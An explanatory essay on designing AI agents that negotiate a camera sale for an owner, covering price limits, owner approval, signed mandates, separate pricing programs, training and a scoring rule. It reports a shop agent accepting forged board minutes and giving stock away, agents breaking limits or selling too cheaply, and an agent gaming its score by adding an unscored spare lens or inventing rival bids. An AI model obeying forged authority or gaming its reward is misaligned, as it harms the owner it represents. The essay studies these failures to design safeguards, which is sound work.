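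Giving an agent specific instructions seems to work better than telling it what attitude to take. Microsoft's more thorough prompt helped GPT-5.4, some buyers in the supply-chain study gained when their prompts understated their patience, and GPT-5 bargained better when given a page of strategy. The higher asking prices in Project Deal fit this pattern, although the aggressive sellers may have had better goods. The camera's owner would probably gain more by telling the agent to "open at $600 and explain why the camera is worth it" than by telling it to "be ruthless".

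### Why a limit doesn't prevent a cheap sale

An owner who doesn't trust the agent to follow instructions can put a check outside the model, such as a simple program that must approve every sale and rejects any price below $400. The agent then can't sell at a loss, however persuasive the buyer is. A similar program that compared prices with costs would have stopped Anthropic's shop agent from selling tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. The program would also apply a changed limit at once, whereas Liu's agents sometimes broke a limit that had changed during the talks.

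But the program treats $401, $460 and $590 alike. It limits the deals the agent can make without changing which of the allowed deals it tends to make. An agent that bargains as if every sale brought a $200 bonus would ask for exactly $400 in the earlier example. The check would never reject anything, and the owner would do no better than by selling to the dealer. Stating the limit in the prompt can even encourage low-priced sales, since Deng and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated their minimum as a target.

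Explicit permission to walk away has the same weakness, because it gives the agent a reason to refuse $380 but none to refuse $460. It is also unclear how much the permission helps. Zhang and colleagues told every model on TERMS-Bench to value ending without a deal at zero, so we can't tell from the near-absence of false agreements there what would have happened without that instruction.

A limit can prevent cheap sales only if the owner sets it above her reservation price. Suppose again that the most the buyer will pay is equally likely to be anywhere from $400 to $600, and that the agent always settles for the lowest price it may accept. With a limit of $400, her reservation price, the owner's average surplus is zero. With a limit of $500, half the buyers pay $500 and her average surplus is $50, the most any single fixed price can achieve. So a well-chosen limit can get respectable results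 even from an agent that only tries to close a deal.

The higher limit has two drawbacks. It makes the agent refuse a buyer who would pay $490, though the owner would gain $90 from that sale. It also requires her to know what buyers are likely to pay. If none of them can pay more than $450, the camera will always go to the dealer.

### Who approves the deal

The owner can recover some of those lost sales by having the agent bring her any offer between $400 and $500. If every buyer who can't afford $500 offers as much as they can and waits for an answer, her average surplus rises from $50 to $75. This assumption is generous, because buyers may learn that she approves lower offers. If they find out she always accepts $450, nobody will pay $500. Three-quarters of buyers can afford $450, so her average surplus falls to $37.50, less than the $50 she gets with a firm limit and no consultation.

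Consulting the owner also works only if the owner can recognise a poor price. Participants in Project Deal rated the weaker model's deals as fair, and estate agents can persuade clients to sell too cheaply. An agent that leans towards agreement might call $460 a strong offer without mentioning that the buyer has just raised it twice. To judge the offer, the owner needs the full history of bids and some recent sale prices, as well as the agent's recommendation.

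Anthropic has been studying how human representatives handle these problems. It has asked law firms how lawyers represent their clients while respecting a fair outcome, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which summarises the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 2026). The company is also considering how often an agent should ask its user for guidance and how far it should trust other agents. Anthropic declined to comment.

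One idea under consideration is a signed mandate, a document stating the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid compares it to a power of attorney. If the signature is digital, only someone with the owner's secret key can produce it, and software can check the signature without relying on the agent's judgement.

In a Wall Street Journal account reprinted by To Vima, someone gave the agent at another office shop a fake document about the business and fake minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended all for-profit sales and the authority of Seymour, the agent acting as chief executive. Seymour eventually accepted this, and everything in the shop became free. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the shop agent may have had too much text to keep track of. A program that accepted new orders only with a valid signature would have rejected the minutes,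 however long the conversation was.

A signature can prove who gave an instruction, but "Sell my camera for a good price" is just as ambiguous after the owner signs it. Part of the mandate should also be private, including the lowest price the owner will accept. A buyer may reasonably want proof that the agent is authorized to sell the camera, but a buyer who sees a $400 minimum will offer $400.

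According to Realtid, the report on the book exchange also draws on the rules for human professionals. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents might need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. A duty to seek the best price addresses cheap sales more directly than a limit does, but it is harder to enforce for a used camera than for a share because the camera has no quoted market price. Certifiers could solve this problem by testing agents against simulated buyers whose limits the certifiers know.

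### Separating the price from the words

A developer can also keep the model that talks to the buyer from setting the price. He and colleagues proposed a negotiator of this kind in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), when language models were much weaker. It has three parts:

- The *parser* turns each message into a short code. "I am willing to pay $15" becomes propose(price=15).
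- The *manager* reads the codes so far and facts such as the item's description, then chooses the next code.
- The *generator* turns that code into a sentence, using the full conversation.

The manager never receives the wording, a restriction that He and colleagues introduced to make the agent's dialogue less likely to degenerate during reinforcement learning. This also helps the camera's owner, because flattery and hard-luck stories have little chance to influence the price. If the manager is a simple program, she can also read its rule for making concessions before the talks begin. And if the generator isn't given her limit, it can't reveal it.

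Recent results suggest that the design works only as well as the manager's strategy. Liu's careful rule-based agent, written with some knowledge of the test, beat every language model, but nearly all the models on TERMS-Bench beat the simple concession programs. Replacing a good language model with a crude rule would therefore cost the owner money. Removing the messages helped two of the three models that Zhang and colleagues tried, which is modest evidence for keeping the counterpart's words out of the decision.

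The restriction also discards useful information. A buyer might write, "I need it for a wedding on Saturday, could you do $450?" The parser would record the $450 offer but lose the deadline, which suggests the buyer could pay more.

A modern version could have a language model estimate the buyer's limit from the conversation and pass only that estimate to a pricing program. This would suit models such as GPT-4o-mini, which gained nothing on TERMS-Bench from knowing the counterpart's limit. But a buyer who convinced the model that they had little money would lower the estimate, and the program would then lower the price.

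### Practising with different alternatives

Unlike limits and separate pricing programs, training can change the model's own tendencies. Most recent projects that train bargainers already reward the agent's own gain. The practice cases also matter, because an agent trained with a correct reward may still not learn to use its principal's outside option.

If the dealer offers $400 in every practice negotiation, an agent that always asks for $500 earns as much as possible, whether or not it has read what the dealer will pay. The table shows what happens when the dealer's offer changes while the buyer's limit is still equally likely to be anywhere from $400 to $600.

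| Dealer's offer | Best asking price | Owner's expected surplus | Expected surplus if the agent asks $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $500 | $50 | $50 |
| $480 | $540 | $18 | $10 |
| $560 | $580 | $2 | −$30 |
| $620 | Sell to the dealer | $0 | −$60 |

When the dealer offers less than $600, the best price is halfway between that offer and $600. If training includes all four cases, always asking for $500 no longer earns the highest reward, so the agent has a reason to learn how its price should depend on the dealer's offer. The agent also learns from the last case to refuse every buyer when the dealer offers more than any of them can pay.

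In that case, the reward for a sale at a loss must be lower than the reward for a refusal. Bergemann and colleagues' surplus reward gave zero for both, and a reward that mixes agreement and surplus could rank the sale higher. The practice cases also need a realistic balance of possible and impossible deals, because an agent that trains mostly on impossible ones may learn to give up early.

This argument follows from how rewards work and would be easy to test. Researchers could train one copy of a model with a dealer's offer that never changes and another with offers that vary, then give both copies offers that neither had seen. If only the second copy adjusted its price, the variety would be the cause.

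### Training an agent to keep secrets

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained models directly to protect their principals, mainly in how they handle information. They wanted an agent to avoid revealing facts the other side could exploit, and to base its decisions on reliable evidence when someone gives it false claims. They wrote 10,298 examples covering bargaining, complaints, applications, and financial, shopping and general advice.

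For the first skill, the agent writes several replies to the same message. A second language model plays the opponent. It hasn't seen the principal's private facts and tries to work them out from each reply. A third model compares these guesses with the truth and also judges how far the reply advances the principal's task. The reward is

reward = progress − 0.5 × leakage

Both quantities run from 0 to 1, and more damaging secrets add more to the leakage. Training raises the probability of replies that score above the group's average.

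Suppose the camera agent has two secrets, the $400 limit with a weight of 3 and the owner's reason for selling with a weight of 1. A reply that reveals only the limit has a leakage of 3/4. If it also makes full progress, it earns 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. A reply that keeps both secrets earns slightly more, 0.67, if it makes two-thirds of the possible progress, but only 0.33 if it makes one-third. In the second case, the agent would earn more by revealing the limit. The penalty may therefore be too lenient for price bargaining, because revealing the limit cost Liu's careful agent its entire surplus.

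For the second skill, the agent chooses between options after reading both sound and manipulated evidence. Its reward is highest when it makes the choice the sound evidence supports and bases its reasons on that evidence. The table shows results for three small models before and after training, and for two leading models that did not receive this training.

| Model | Leakage | Progress on the task | Correct decisions |
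|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% → 19.0% | 52.5% → 59.5% | 53.7% → 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% → 5.6% | 58.1% → 62.8% | 58.6% → 71.3% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% → 13.0% | 51.5% → 62.5% | 51.6% → 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 65.8% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 65.0% | 84.1% |

The trained models revealed much less and still made more progress, so they hadn't just learned to say nothing. A prompt about loyalty was less reliable than training. It cut Llama's leakage to 19.3% but barely changed leakage in the other two small models. It did raise Qwen3-4B's rate of correct decisions to 73.2%, higher than training did.

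The gains carried over to new conditions. Against an opponent they hadn't faced in training, Qwen and Llama kept more than 80% of their reduction in leakage. Qwen3-4B's overall failure rate on Li and Shi's test fell from 41.7% to 12.0%. Leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher when Huang and colleagues left out the opponent's guesses and judged each reply directly against the list of secrets.

An agent could also protect a secret by lying about it, so the researchers had a judge look for false or misleading statements in 500 replies from each model, then checked the flagged ones by hand. Such statements appeared in at most 3.1% of replies, about as often before training as after.

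Trained agents still failed in two ways. They sometimes made a legitimate request and then volunteered a revealing fact. For example, a camera agent might refuse to name its limit but explain that the owner is moving on Friday. Agents also sometimes ignored the false claims but drew the wrong conclusion from sound evidence.

The study gives less evidence about price. It scores single replies, and although its progress score penalises bad concessions, that score has only four levels. An agent could keep the $400 limit completely secret and still come down to $460 because the buyer kept objecting. Secrecy removes one cause of low sale prices, but the agent also needs a reward for the price it gets.

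### A scoring rule for the camera

A developer could combine the owner's main concerns in one score for each negotiation:

score = surplus − 2 × rounds − 500 × lies found

The surplus is what the owner gains over the dealer's current offer, so it is zero when the agent doesn't sell to the buyer. Each round costs $2 even when the talks fail, which gives the agent a reason to leave when a deal looks impossible.

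The penalty needed to deter lying depends on how often the developer's checker catches a lie. A lie can raise the price by at most $200, the width of the bargaining zone. If the checker catches half of all lies, the penalty has to exceed $400 to make lying unprofitable on average, and $500 leaves some margin.

| Outcome | Surplus | Charge for delay | Charge for lies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
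| Sells at $460 after 3 rounds | $60 | $6 | $0 | 54 |
| Sells at $550 after 10 rounds | $150 | $20 | $0 | 130 |
| Refuses a final offer of $380 after 2 rounds | $0 | $4 | $0 | −4 |
| Sells at $380 after 2 rounds | −$20 | $4 | $0 | −24 |
| Invents a rival bid, sells at $590 after 6 rounds, and the checker finds the lie | $190 | $12 | $500 | −322 |

An agent that lies scores 178 if the checker misses the lie. The checker misses half the time, so the average score for lying is −72, well below the score for an honest sale at $460.

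The rule also ranks the firm and yielding agents sensibly. If the firm agent always holds out ten rounds for $550 and the yielding agent settles at $460 after three, their average scores are 100 and 53.40. The yielding agent would score higher only if each round cost the owner more than about $8.66. An owner in a hurry can raise the charge per round, which gives the agent a reason to settle sooner.

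The agent can still cheat by giving away something that the score doesn't count. Suppose a buyer will pay $500 for the camera, or $560 if the agent includes a spare lens that the owner could have sold for $120. Including the lens raises the scored surplus from $100 to $160 but cuts the owner's real gain from $100 to $40. The agent hasn't lied or caused any delay, and it has stayed well above the limit. Something similar happened in Anthropic's shop, where refunds and store credits rose after discounts fell.

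The developer could subtract the value of the lens, but the agent might then offer free delivery, a generous returns policy or a discount on the owner's next sale. The developer would have to subtract the value of each of these too, and training would push the agent towards any favour the developer had left out.
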